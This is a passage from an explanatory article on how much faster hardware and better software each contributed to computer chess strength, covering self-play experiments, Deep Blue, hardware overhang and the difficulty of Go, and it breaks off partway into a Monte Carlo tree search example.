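| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 |
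| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

The ten doublings from 4,000 nodes to 4 million, a speed-up of about a thousand, add 1,617 rating points. The first five contribute 1,060 of them and the last five 557. The first doubling gave the faster copy an expected score of 85%, and the last gave it 61%. So even for one program, the rating gain from a thousandfold speed-up depends on how many nodes it searches to begin with.

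On average, each doubling added about 87% as many points as the one before. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, all further doublings together would add only about 550 points, though this is a simple extrapolation from one program.

Andreas Strangmüller's 2016 experiment with Komodo 9.3, another leading program, included much longer games. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results of eight matches of 3,000 games, in which one copy of the program had twice as much time as the other. The times below are for the copy with more time, which also got a small time bonus with each move.

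| Longer time per game | Gain in Elo points | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 144 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 5.8% |
| 40 seconds | 133 | 41.3% | 54.0% | 4.7% |
| 80 seconds | 112 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 5.4% |
| 160 seconds | 101 | 32.7% | 63.0% | 4.3% |
| 320 seconds | 93 | 30.5% | 65.3% | 4.2% |
| 640 seconds | 73 | 25.2% | 70.5% | 4.4% |
| 1,280 seconds | 59 | 21.8% | 73.2% | 5.1% |
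| 2,560 seconds | 51 | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% |

Here too, each doubling was worth about 86% of the one before. In the last match, where one side had 43 minutes and the other 21, the extra time was worth about half as much as Regan found it to be for people.

Stockfish's developers have measured the effect of eight times the thinking time, which is three doublings. Against a copy that had 60 seconds for the game, the copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, which corresponds to a gain of 218 points, or 73 per doubling. From a base of 10 seconds, two related matches imply a gain of about 393 points, or 131 per doubling. Small speed improvements also add less strength in longer games. A 1% speed-up adds about 2.1 points in 10-second games and 1.4 in 60-second games.

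They also tested a real change of speed in August 2023, by switching off the routine that lets Stockfish's neural network reuse most of its work from one position to the next. Stockfish ran 46% slower and lost 68 points, give or take 10, or about 76 points per halving of speed.

Faster hardware today often means more processor cores rather than a faster one. Extra cores add somewhat less playing strength than an equal increase in speed because the program cannot divide the search among them perfectly. In 60-second games, Stockfish gained 179 points from eight cores and 218 from eight times as much thinking time. With 64 cores, it had to search about twice as many nodes in total to play as well as it did on one core, although this loss shrinks in longer games.

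A faster program also needs more memory. A chess program stores positions it has examined in a hash table to avoid searching them again, and a faster program fills the table sooner. In games of four minutes a side, Stockfish played as well with 64 megabytes as with 256, but lost 21 points with 16 megabytes and 95 with one. Strangmüller gave Komodo 128 megabytes in every match, however long the games, so part of the decline in his last few matches may come from a crowded table. If Komodo resembles Stockfish in this respect, the effect would be about ten points per doubling, too small to explain most of the decline.

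### The same speed in better software

Some researchers have used "go-deep" experiments instead of matches. The program searches a set of positions one ply deeper at a time, and the experimenter records how often each extra ply changes its choice of move. Newborn, who introduced the method in 1985, assumed that a move found by a deeper search is usually a better one. In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Newborn applied the method to 347 positions with Hyatt's program Crafty. Between 9 and 14 plies, each extra ply changed the program's choice in 15% to 17% of positions, and the rate hardly declined with depth. Heinz's program DarkThought still changed its choice at a rate of about 15% up to 16 plies.

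These results don't necessarily contradict the Fritz matches, because a count of changed moves doesn't measure how much each change improves play. A switch between two equally good moves counts as much as one that avoids losing a rook. The rate of changes could stay the same while the average improvement shrinks.

Guid and Bratko (2007) used the go-deep method on a much larger scale, with more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that how quickly returns diminish depends on the value of the position, the quality of the program's evaluation function and, to some extent, the phase of the game and the amount of material. The benefit of extra speed therefore depends partly on the software, and a result measured on one program may not hold for another.

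The 1990 results for HiTech and LoTech were consistent with this, since LoTech, which had less chess knowledge, gained more from each extra ply (232 points against 195). One would expect this if search made up for some of what the evaluation function lacked. But each match had only 16 games, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Stockfish's developers collected better data by having versions 7 to 15 play very fast games, five seconds a side, and measuring what a 20% difference in thinking time was worth to each version. In games from unbalanced openings, it was worth about 40 points from version 7 to version 11 and still 37.5 in version 12, the first to use a neural network for evaluation. It then fell to 28 in version 13 and 24.5 in version 15. With two other sets of openings, the value of extra time also ended well below its level in version 11.

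The timing suggests that better judgement left fewer mistakes for extra search to correct. However, version 15 was also more than 600 points stronger than version 7. Stronger programs draw more often, whatever makes them stronger, so the test cannot separate the two explanations.

The newest measurements come from John Kominek, who described them in November 2025 in *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion with Thorsten Czub, Larry Kaufman and others. He doubled the nodes per move for five versions of Stockfish and recorded each version's largest gain from a single doubling.

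| Version | Largest gain from one doubling, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 1.31 | 100 |
| Stockfish 2.11 | 119 |
| Stockfish 5 | 150 |
| Stockfish 11 | 229 |
| Stockfish 16 | 319 |

By this measure, newer software gains more from faster hardware, but in the five-second games it gained less. The two results are consistent because Stockfish 16 made its largest gain at very low node counts. A newer version apparently gains strength quickly over its first few thousand nodes and then levels off, while an older version improves slowly for longer. Kominek described the curve of strength against computation as a distorted S. In his view, experimenters in the 1980s found constant gains because their machines were on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

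Kominek acknowledged that fixing the number of nodes has drawbacks. The program cannot save time on easy moves to use on hard ones, and the work Stockfish does per node has changed by a factor of about two between versions. Neither problem is large enough to explain a threefold difference in the gain.

Ferreira (2013) tried to place a program on the human rating scale, which self-play alone cannot do. He had Houdini 1.5a play matches at different depths to find the rating differences, and he too found diminishing returns. He then estimated a rating for the 20-ply version by analysing the quality of play at the 2013 Candidates Tournament, where leading grandmasters competed for the right to challenge the world champion. From that rating, he used the match results to calculate ratings for the other depths. The weakness of this method is that errors in the self-play differences accumulate as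 the depth gets further from 20 plies.

### Why the gains shrink

"Diminishing returns" can mean several things in these results, and some of them have more to do with the rating scale than with chess.

Kaufman, a chess grandmaster who worked on Komodo, pointed out in the same forum discussion as Kominek that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 Elo means the stronger side scores ten times as much as its opponent. If each doubling of speed adds 100 Elo, this ratio is multiplied by 1.78 with each doubling and by 316 after ten. Kaufman guessed that the ratio grows roughly in proportion to speed, which would mean 120 Elo per doubling. Houdini 3 gained more than 120 per doubling until it reached about half a million nodes a move, and less after that.

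The rating scale is logarithmic, so a chart of rating against raw speed flattens even when every doubling of speed adds the same number of points. This cannot be why Houdini's gain per doubling fell from 303 points to 79, because counting in doublings puts speed on a logarithmic scale too.

Self-play is a more likely source of distortion. Two copies of a program have the same evaluation function and therefore the same weaknesses in judging positions. The deeper copy searches nearly everything its opponent does and more, so the extra depth is almost the only thing that can decide the game. Against a different program, other strengths and weaknesses would also matter, and the same extra depth would probably gain fewer points. Heinz noted that the size of this effect was unresolved. The effect would make every gain in the tables too large, but it would explain the decline only if it weakened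 as programs searched deeper, which none of these experiments tested.

Draws explain much more. In the Fritz matches, the deeper copy lost about as often at 12 plies as at 7, but many of its wins turned into draws. The same thing happened with Komodo. The copy with more time won 7.7 games for each loss in the first match and still won 4.3 for each loss in the last, when 77% of the games were drawn.

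The growing number of draws accounts for an estimated two thirds of the decline. If draws had stayed at 49% and only the ratio of wins to losses had fallen, from 7.7 to 4.3, the gain from a doubling would have dropped from 144 points to 114. It actually dropped to 51, so draws account for the other 63 of the 93 points lost. (Changing the draws first and the ratio second attributes even more to draws, 81 points.) For Fritz, the same calculation attributes to draws 43 of the 75 points lost between the first match and the last. The rest of the decline is a real weakening of the advantage, since the faster side also won a smaller share of the decisive games.

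The rise in draws also appears on rating lists, where programs play each other rather than themselves. On one list that the Chessprogramming Wiki cites, draws rose from 31% to 41% when the programs had two hours for 40 moves instead of four minutes. A participant in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* concluded from such lists that the draw rate depends much more on two programs' average strength than on the difference in their strength.

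The choice of opening positions strongly affects how many games are drawn, and therefore the ratings. When Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 in 60-second games, it led by 164 points from unbalanced openings, in which one side starts with an advantage, but by only 72 from more ordinary ones. The developers therefore also use a measure based on pairs of games, in which each program plays both sides of the same opening. It compares how many pairs each program wins and leaves out tied pairs. By that measure, the lead was 221 with the unbalanced openings and 205 with the ordinary ones. The developers of Stockfish 17.1 reported a gain of only up to 20 points over its predecessor, although it won close to twice as many pairs as it lost.

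Programs draw more because they make fewer mistakes, and there is a limit to how few mistakes a player can make, so draws are more than an accident of the scale. If chess is a draw with best play, every real mistake loses the game, and each side makes 66 moves (about the average in Heinz's matches), then a player who makes one such mistake in 100 moves will lose 48% of games against a perfect opponent and draw the rest. This puts the perfect player 184 points ahead. If the imperfect player halves the rate of mistakes, the gap closes to 101 points, a gain of 83.

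A player who makes one mistake in 1,000 moves trails a perfect player by only 22 points, and halving the mistakes gains just 11. This player improves by the same proportion as the first but has little left to gain. This is the mechanism that Junghanns and colleagues proposed, applied here to a player who rarely makes mistakes.

Kominek gave a similar explanation for the ceiling on his curves. When a pair of programs makes about one mistake in 1,000 moves, nearly all their games are draws, and more speed can't separate them by much. With his openings, he saw the limit close to 4000 on a widely used rating list for programs. Graham Laight, another participant in the discussion, had suggested 4500, which Kominek thought reasonable for unbalanced openings. With balanced openings, the limit would be lower than either figure. He argued that the ceiling exists because chess games are short. If they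 lasted a million moves, even very rare mistakes would decide them, and there would be room for more classes of player above today's best.

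## How much of the progress in computer chess came from hardware?

In those experiments a program played against copies of itself, so only the extra search could account for the gain. The history of computer chess has no such control, because since the 1950s faster machines and better programs have usually arrived in the same years. A rising rating therefore does not show which of the two produced it. Even Deep Blue owed a good deal to its software, though people often remember it as a victory for hardware.

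### Inside Deep Blue

*Deep Blue*, a paper by the computer's designers (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002), lists five reasons for the computer's success. Two are mainly hardware: a chip that could search chess positions by itself, and a system that ran many of these chips in parallel. The others are a strong emphasis on search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

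According to Hsu, the 1997 machine had 30 IBM workstation processors, which controlled 480 chess chips. The chips could in theory examine about a billion positions a second, five times what the whole machine sustained. In a twelve-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, which led to about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four plies further, reaching about a million positions, and the chips searched the last four plies from there. The processors controlled the first eight of the twelve plies, though they handled less than 1% of the positions.

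The processors had so few positions to handle that they could run slow, selective software without holding up the search. They followed forcing lines to about 40 plies and ordinary lines to about 12. At the end of each line, the chips ran a quiescence search, which follows captures and some checks until the position is calm enough to score. This deals with Shannon's problem of scoring a position halfway through an exchange of queens.

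Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one that lacked it but searched four plies deeper. Searching four plies deeper can multiply the number of positions by a thousand, whereas quiescence search multiplies it by two to four. This software technique, already standard by the late 1970s, could therefore help a program as much as making it run several hundred times faster.

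The evaluation function was on the chips too. A fast part added up the values of the pieces on their squares in a single clock cycle. A slow part took 11 cycles to scan the board for pawn structure, pinned pieces, trapped pieces, king safety and many other features, and the chips needed it for only about 15% of positions at realistic depths. The slow part scored the safety of an uncastled king, for instance, by blending three scores, one for castling on each side and one for staying in the centre, according to how easy castling was and how safe each destination looked. The designers could adjust the weight of each feature by hand, and they also experimented with setting weights so that the machine chose grandmasters' moves more often. In the opening, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves with a good record in the grandmaster database.

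### What changed between 1996 and 1997

The first match with Kasparov, in Philadelphia in 1996, stood at 2–2 after four games. By then, according to Hsu, Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily to take the match 4–2. Something similar had happened in 1984, when the international master David Levy played Cray Blitz, a supercomputer program about as strong as he was. Levy steered for positions that computers misjudged and won 4–0.

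For the rematch, Hsu's team therefore prioritized chess knowledge over speed. They redesigned the chip to hold as many positional features as possible, and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, suggested improvements to the evaluation. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge. They could also have made it faster by adding processors and chips, since IBM's design in theory allowed for thousands of processors. Hsu noted in 1999 that at least one system of the same type already had more than 4,000 processors, enough for a chess machine over a hundred times faster with the same chips.

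Kasparov and Deep Blue were level after five games of their 1997 match, and Kasparov resigned the sixth to lose 3.5–2.5. Deep Blue's team had changed some of the evaluation weights between games, so he did not play quite the same program throughout. Deep Blue was also about twice as fast as in 1996, and six games are too few to tell how much each change contributed.

A hardware bug in early 1997 provided a better test. It slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so that it examined about as many positions a second as the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The slowed chip won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. A player 200 rating points stronger than its opponent should score 76%, and would win ten games in a row no more than about 6% of the time. Hsu therefore claims about 95% confidence that the chip was at least 200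 points stronger than its opponents.

This is good evidence that Deep Blue's strength did not come only from the number of positions it searched per second. But the two sides had unequal hardware. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to match the chip's work on one position. On that estimate, even the slowed chip did the work of at least 7 billion instructions a second, while the personal computer's 180 MHz processor could do at most about half a billion. The extra chess knowledge took a lot of extra computation. Hsu also warns that the chips beat the commercial programs by repeatedly exploiting the same few weaknesses, so the margin is weak evidence of their strength against people.

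### New programs on old computers

Another way to separate software from hardware is to fix a level of play and measure how much less computation a newer program needs to reach it. Hippke (2020) did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* with Stockfish 8, released in 2016. He limited the number of nodes it could search in a game and had it play about 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older programs whose ratings served as a reference. He then used old benchmarks to work out how fast a computer would have to be to search that many nodes under tournament conditions.

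Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2850, about Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions a second. An Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994 runs about 70 million. So with the software of 2016, an ordinary desktop computer could apparently have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue did. By Hsu's count, Deep Blue did the work of 8 trillion instructions a second, over 100,000 times as much. That ratio somewhat overstates the newer software's advantage, because nobody writing for a desktop computer would have used 40,000 instructions on each position. Hippke compared the newer software with the best ordinary programs of each period and found that it was ahead by slightly more than ten years at most, or by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

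His estimates of computing speed may be off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, which hardly matters compared with a factor of 100. He kept the memory constant at all speeds, although a real 486 would usually have had less. That probably matters little too, since Stockfish loses less than 100 points even with a hash table of one megabyte. The rating is less certain because it comes from games between programs, and Levy's result against Cray Blitz shows that a strong human with time to prepare can do much better than the ratings predict.

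This method measures the benefit of newer software on an old machine, at an old level of play, and the result depends on which machine the experimenter chooses. Hippke found that Stockfish 8's advantage shrank on computers from before the 486. He explains that a very slow machine cannot do much with any algorithm. The method may also underestimate software progress, because hardly anyone still tries to write the best possible chess program for a slow computer.

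### Old programs on new computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered a prize of up to $10,000 for running the experiment in the other direction as well. He distinguished three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. A new program on an old computer benefits only from the better software. The extra time an old program needs on a new computer to match a new program reflects both the better software and the adaptation.

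Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. The new program might beat the old one using 1% of the old hardware, a factor of 100, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. Adaptation would then account for the difference between 100 and 10,000. He also wanted the experimenter to match the old machine's memory and to leave out opening books and endgame tables, since large computers may have produced them.

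Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first matched Stockfish against Rebel 6, an old version of a program that was among the strongest from 1980 to 2005. Running on a modern computer, Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games. This shows that Stockfish was far stronger but not by how much, because under the Elo formula no finite rating difference gives a score of 100%. He therefore compared two versions of Stockfish closer in strength, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021.

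Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The software gains were therefore equivalent to five doublings of computing speed, compared with three from hardware. Hippke gives a range of 30 to 35 for the factor of 32, which looks too narrow, because chance alone would produce a standard error of about half a doubling in a match of 100 games, the minimum he recommends. All the games were played at 30 seconds or less, so the factor may be different at tournament speed.

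With eight times the computation, version 3 gained about 189 rating points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a rating list that includes many programs, and 631 points in Stockfish's own tests, where versions play only each other. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress.

This division uses the wrong total. Both gaps are between the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the gain from software. The whole advance from 2013 to 2021 is that gain plus the gain from hardware, so hardware's share is 189/(189 + 379), or 33%, on the wider list and 189/(189 + 631), or 23%, in Stockfish's own tests. The two gaps also give some idea of how much self-play exaggerates differences in strength, which Heinz left open. Here the factor was about 1.7, though the difference was between versions rather than search depths.

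In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke gave a rougher estimate that shows how easily such percentages change. He credited software with 700 points over eight years and hardware with 375, and rounded this to 70% and 30%. He had assumed 70 points per doubling of computing power and a 400-fold increase, but 400-fold is 8.6 doublings, which would give hardware about 600 points and nearly half of the progress. With the eightfold increase that he later measured, hardware would contribute 210 points, or 23%.

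### Fitting the historical record

Researchers can also estimate the effect of hardware without experiments, from the ratings that programs achieved over the years. The ratings cover a much longer period, but researchers have to assume that they can separate the effects of hardware and software even though both improved together.

Grace (2013) gathered several of these records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests programs on standard computers, and the rating of the top program on its list rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, or 1,100 in all. The association's computers ran at about 2 MHz in 1984 and at 1,200 MHz in 2007, a 600-fold increase, or a little over nine doublings. Hardware would account for about half of the 1,100 points if each doubling added 60 points, a figure Grace found in chess forums, and for more than four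 fifths if each added 100, as Newborn estimated. Both estimates of hardware's share are probably too low, because later processors also do more work in each clock cycle.

David Levy and Monroe Newborn had earlier argued that each extra ply was worth 200 rating points, and that the best programs' ratings rose by that much between 1978 and 1989 for each ply that faster hardware added. Grace finds this implausible because it would mean that software contributed almost nothing in eleven years. Software clearly mattered in her more recent data, where the 2006 version of the program Rybka was about 200 points weaker than a later version on equivalent hardware.

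The gains from hardware and software are hard to separate. In 2008, for example, the Swedish association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the programs on its list gained 120 points on average. Grace used another list to estimate that each doubling of the cores was worth 30 to 60 points and the new operating system about 30. This leaves between 0 and 30 points for the doubled processor speed, much less than the forum figure of 60. At about the same time, Rybka 3 took first place on the Swedish list. Other lists also showed a large jump then, although their hardware had not changed, so both the new program and the new computers must have contributed.

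*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) fitted a line to the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the computing power they used. The data came from games between computers and humans up to 2006, and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. On average, the programs gained 37.6 rating points a year, while their computing power grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. This is close to the 200 points that Deep Blue's designers had assumed in their planning. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

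The 88% figure does not measure how much of the progress hardware caused. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power is really worth only 166 points, or 50 per doubling, and better software adds about 11 points every year. Computing power that grows by 38% a year increases tenfold in a little over seven years, so it would contribute 23 points a year, and hardware and software together would add 34. Fitting a line to computing power alone would attribute all 34 points to it and give 242 points per tenfold increase, the same figure that Thompson and colleagues found. If hardware and software both improved steadily, computing power would also "explain" nearly all of the variation.

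Thompson and colleagues argue for a causal interpretation, based on all five fields they studied. The self-play experiments also clearly show that speed has a large effect. But the chess data alone cannot show how much of the 88% is due to software that improved alongside the hardware.

### Why there is no fixed split

The economic model that Thompson and colleagues start from gives a reason to distrust any such percentage. It multiplies computing power, raised to some exponent, by a factor for how productively people use it, so an improvement in one makes the other more valuable.

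Stockfish's developers have measured software progress in chess with time odds, giving an older version of the engine extra thinking time to see how much it needs to match a newer one. They compared Stockfish 14, from 2021, with Stockfish 17, from 2024. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds for the game, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long. When Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds, Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as long, a figure extrapolated from games at odds of up to 8 to 1. At 8 to 1, Stockfish 17 still led by 46 points from unbalanced openings. Going from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1 had cut its lead by 42 points, so one more doubling should have brought the two about level.

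These results can be used to work out hardware's share of a combined improvement. Suppose a player in 2021 runs Stockfish 14 for 10 seconds, and later gets Stockfish 17 and a computer six times as fast. With the same 10 seconds, the new combination is as strong as Stockfish 14 would be with 960 seconds on the old computer, or 96 times the original thinking time. The faster computer's share of this gain depends on which improvement one counts first.

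| Order | Gain from the faster computer | Gain from the new software | Computer's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer first | 6 times | 16 times | 39% |
| Software first | 16 times | 6 times | 61% |

The computer's measured contribution depends on whether the player buys it before or after the new software. If the computer comes first, it gives Stockfish 14 six times as much search. If the software comes first, the same computer takes Stockfish 17 from 10 seconds to 60, and Stockfish 14 would need 16 times as much search, from 60 seconds to 960, to match that improvement. Both calculations are correct, and nothing about chess makes one order the right one. The same problem affects Hippke's percentages and any others that divide progress between hardware and software.

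Pruning explains part of this interaction. Better pruning lowers a program's effective branching factor, which saves more nodes the deeper the program searches. In one search from the starting position, Stockfish 14 needed 3.4 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to complete depth 20 and 6 times as many to complete depth 30. The depths of the two versions are not quite comparable, but the growing ratio fits the growing time odds. The software adapted to bigger computers that Christiano describes would show the same pattern, since better pruning helps most on a machine that can search deep.

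The effect does not show up in Elo ratings. From unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 165 points in the fast games and by almost the same margin in the slower ones. With more ordinary openings, its lead fell from 108 points in the fast games to 72 in the slower ones. But each doubling of time is worth fewer points in slower games, so the same lead in points represents more doublings there. Time odds avoid this problem because two players who score equally are level on any rating scale.

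The Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list that runs every version of Stockfish on the same desktop processor, shows that the measured gain from software depends on the length of the games. Between version 8 in 2016 and version 18 in January 2026, Stockfish gained 521 points in 8-second games but only 348 in 60-second games, or 56 and 38 points a year. The lower rate matches the yearly gain that Thompson and colleagues found for hardware and software together, although ratings from different lists are only roughly comparable. A large part of Stockfish's gain came in 2020, when version 12 introduced the neural network.

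### Hardware overhang

Hippke ran his experiment to measure what AI forecasters call a hardware overhang, which exists when current hardware could perform much better with better software. Chess had an overhang in 1994, because a desktop computer of that year could have played at Kasparov's level with a better program. Hippke expects future algorithms to use today's hardware more efficiently by a similar factor of 100 to 1,000. This is a guess from one case, and he suspects that further gains on a machine as slow as the 486 will be small.

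The faster computers of later years probably helped to produce Stockfish 8, so the experiment does not show that anyone could have written it in 1994. Stockfish's developers decide which changes to keep by playing test games, and it takes tens of thousands of games to detect an improvement of two rating points. At tournament speed, one 486 would have needed decades for a single test like this. Programmers in 1994 could have had some of the same ideas without such tests, but they would have had trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

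Chess programs did not make the sudden leap that an overhang might produce once somebody finds the missing software. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the best rating on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found none as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to about four years of progress, and some of that came from the new computers. Programmers used up the overhang of 1994 through many small improvements, while hardware was also improving. A single discovery worth a factor of 100 would have had a different effect, and the chess record does not rule out such a discovery in another field.

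The term sometimes refers to a different situation, in which creating a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has enough hardware to create it can then run many copies at once. Hippke mentions this case for neural networks, but his test of Stockfish 8 does not cover it, because he measured only the computation that the finished program uses during a game.

Neural networks may also leave less of an overhang on old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program that relies on a large neural network, lost more strength on slow processors than Stockfish 8 did. On a 200 MHz Pentium it would still have had a rating of about 3000, but Stockfish 8 reached that level with about half the computation. Some older computers have too little memory to run the larger networks.

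## Why did search speed not master Go?

Ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best Go programs still could not beat good human players. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, nevertheless predicted that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years. He expected it to win by brute force, as Deep Blue had, searching so many positions that a crude evaluation of each would be enough. He thought Deep Blue's evaluation function was probably no better than an average amateur at evaluating a single position.

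In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. A player captures a connected block of enemy stones by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones, usually no more than nine, and the size of this handicap measures the difference in strength.

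Early Go programs were very weak, measured by the handicap they needed against humans. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) describes yearly matches between the best program and three young humans, often student professionals. A program first won with a handicap of 17 stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997. By 2000, none had won with nine.

### More moves, and positions that counting cannot score

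The first player in Go has 361 possible moves, the second has 360, and so on. Hsu put the average at 200 or more possible moves a turn, over a typical game of about 200 moves. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012) also gives about 200 possible moves a turn, compared with 37 in chess, but puts the length of a typical game at 300 turns. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) put Go's branching factor at more than 250.

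The difference between Go and chess grows quickly with search depth. With six times as many moves to consider per turn, a Go program faces 10 million times as many lines as a chess program after nine moves, according to Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*. Even with perfectly ordered alpha-beta search, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need more than seven days to search 12 plies in Go, compared with about 18 seconds in chess.

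The formula for the extra plies from faster hardware gives a less discouraging result. The table applies it to a thousandfold speed-up, assuming 35 possible moves a turn in chess and 200 in Go. The last row adds null-move pruning, which by Hsu's estimate reduces the effective branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of possible moves.

| Pruning | Extra plies in chess | Extra plies in Go |
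|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Perfectly ordered alpha-beta | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Alpha-beta with null-move pruning | 7.8 | 5.2 |

With equally good pruning, a speed-up therefore adds about two thirds as many plies in Go as in chess. Each ply also covers a smaller part of the game, because a Go game is several times longer. Still, if the number of moves had been the only obstacle, faster computers should have improved Go programs steadily, though more slowly than chess programs.

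The other obstacle was evaluating positions. Counting pieces works fairly well in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and a stone on the board may already be impossible to save. A block of stones that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and cannot legally play in either. A block that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a safe block is usually dead, even if the opponent never captures it. A player has to look several moves ahead to tell which stones are safe, and the answer for one block may depend on its neighbours.

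Even a correct count of living stones and territory would not fully evaluate a position, because a player with less territory may be better placed for the rest of the game. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the best evaluation functions known in 2012 judged positions at the level of a beginner. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Kierulf (2015) considered the lack of a simple evaluation function a bigger problem than the number of moves.

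This limits the value of extra depth, because a Go program that searches two plies further usually reaches another position it cannot score.

### How Hsu proposed to overcome both obstacles

Hsu proposed dealing with the large number of moves in Go by null-move pruning, a technique already common in chess programs, though Deep Blue did not use it. The program searches as if a player had passed, letting the opponent move twice in a row. If a fairly shallow search shows that the player still has a good position, the real position must be very good, and the program can stop analysing that line. This sometimes goes wrong in chess, because passing is illegal and there are positions in which a player loses only because he has to move. Go does not have this problem, because players are allowed to pass.

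Alpha-beta search and null-move pruning together would reduce Go's 200 possible moves per turn to an effective branching factor of about 3.8, which is lower than that of chess with alpha-beta search alone. Hsu concluded that a machine with Deep Blue's speed could search 12 plies in Go, although it could not properly evaluate the positions it reached.

The arithmetic does not account for null-move pruning's own reliance on the evaluation function. The method abandons a line when the position after the pass still looks good, so a program that cannot tell living stones from dead ones will prune the wrong lines. Hsu's solution to the first problem therefore works only if he also solves the second.

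For the second problem, he proposed using search to work out each group's status and storing the result. Working out whether one group lives may mean searching between 1,000 and a million positions. A typical game may have more than ten such groups at once, and if they all affected one another, the number of positions could in the worst case approach a million to the tenth power. Human players avoid most of this work by settling a group's status once and checking it again only when something relevant changes.

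Hsu wanted the machine to do the same by recording which points on the board a result depended on, then reusing the result elsewhere in the tree until somebody played on one of those points. In chess, a similar method had made the search tree three or four times smaller, but the bookkeeping slowed the program by the same factor. Hsu expected it to work better in Go, where fights usually occupy a small part of a large board. He thought it "conceivable" that evaluating a position would then require searching no more nodes than settling a single group, which took 1,000 to a million.

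This would require much faster hardware. Hsu estimated that a single modern chip could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, that 480 such chips working together would add at least another factor of 100, and that ten years of progress in chip manufacturing would add a third factor of 100. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue and would examine more than 100 trillion positions a second.

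At the upper estimate of a million nodes per evaluation, evaluating positions would use up the entire speed-up, and the machine would search about as deep in Go as Deep Blue did in chess. Hsu's gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second would be enough. That is only 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, so the number of nodes per evaluation would have to be close to his lower estimate.

The hardware forecast is the less doubtful part of this plan. A hundredfold gain in ten years requires speed to double every 18 months, and doubling every two years would give only a factor of 32. With an effective branching factor of 3.8, that shortfall would reduce the search depth by less than one ply. But if evaluation required a thousand times as much computation as his upper estimate, the machine would search only about seven plies deep instead of 12.

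Hsu also assumed that the best Go players calculate about as deeply as the best chess players, so that a search as large as Deep Blue's would be enough to beat them. He offered no measurements to support this.

### Scoring positions with random games

By then, most researchers had turned instead to playing each position out to the end of the game, where counting does work. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann wrote a program called Gobble that simulated many random games from a position and preferred the moves that won most often. Gobble was much weaker than the conventional programs of its day because it had no search tree to explore the replies to its moves.

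In 2006 researchers added the tree, and the result was Monte Carlo tree search. The program starts with only the current position in its tree and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Selection. It follows moves down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the highest score under a formula given below.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds the position after that move to the tree.
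3. Playout. From there it plays random or partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Update. It records the win or loss at every position it passed through in the tree, and forgets the moves of the playout.

The formula in the first step balances two aims. The program should spend most of its time on moves that have done well, but it should also retry moves that may only have been unlucky. If the program has visited a position N times and tried a move n times, winning w of those playouts for the side to move, then the move's score is

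w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm and C is a constant that the programmer adjusts. The first term is the share of playouts won. The second is a bonus that is large for moves with few tries, and the sum is called an upper confidence bound, or UCB.

Suppose the program has run 100 playouts from a position with three moves, and C is 1.

| Move | Wins | Tries | Share won | Bonus | Score | Score if A's next playout loses |
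|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
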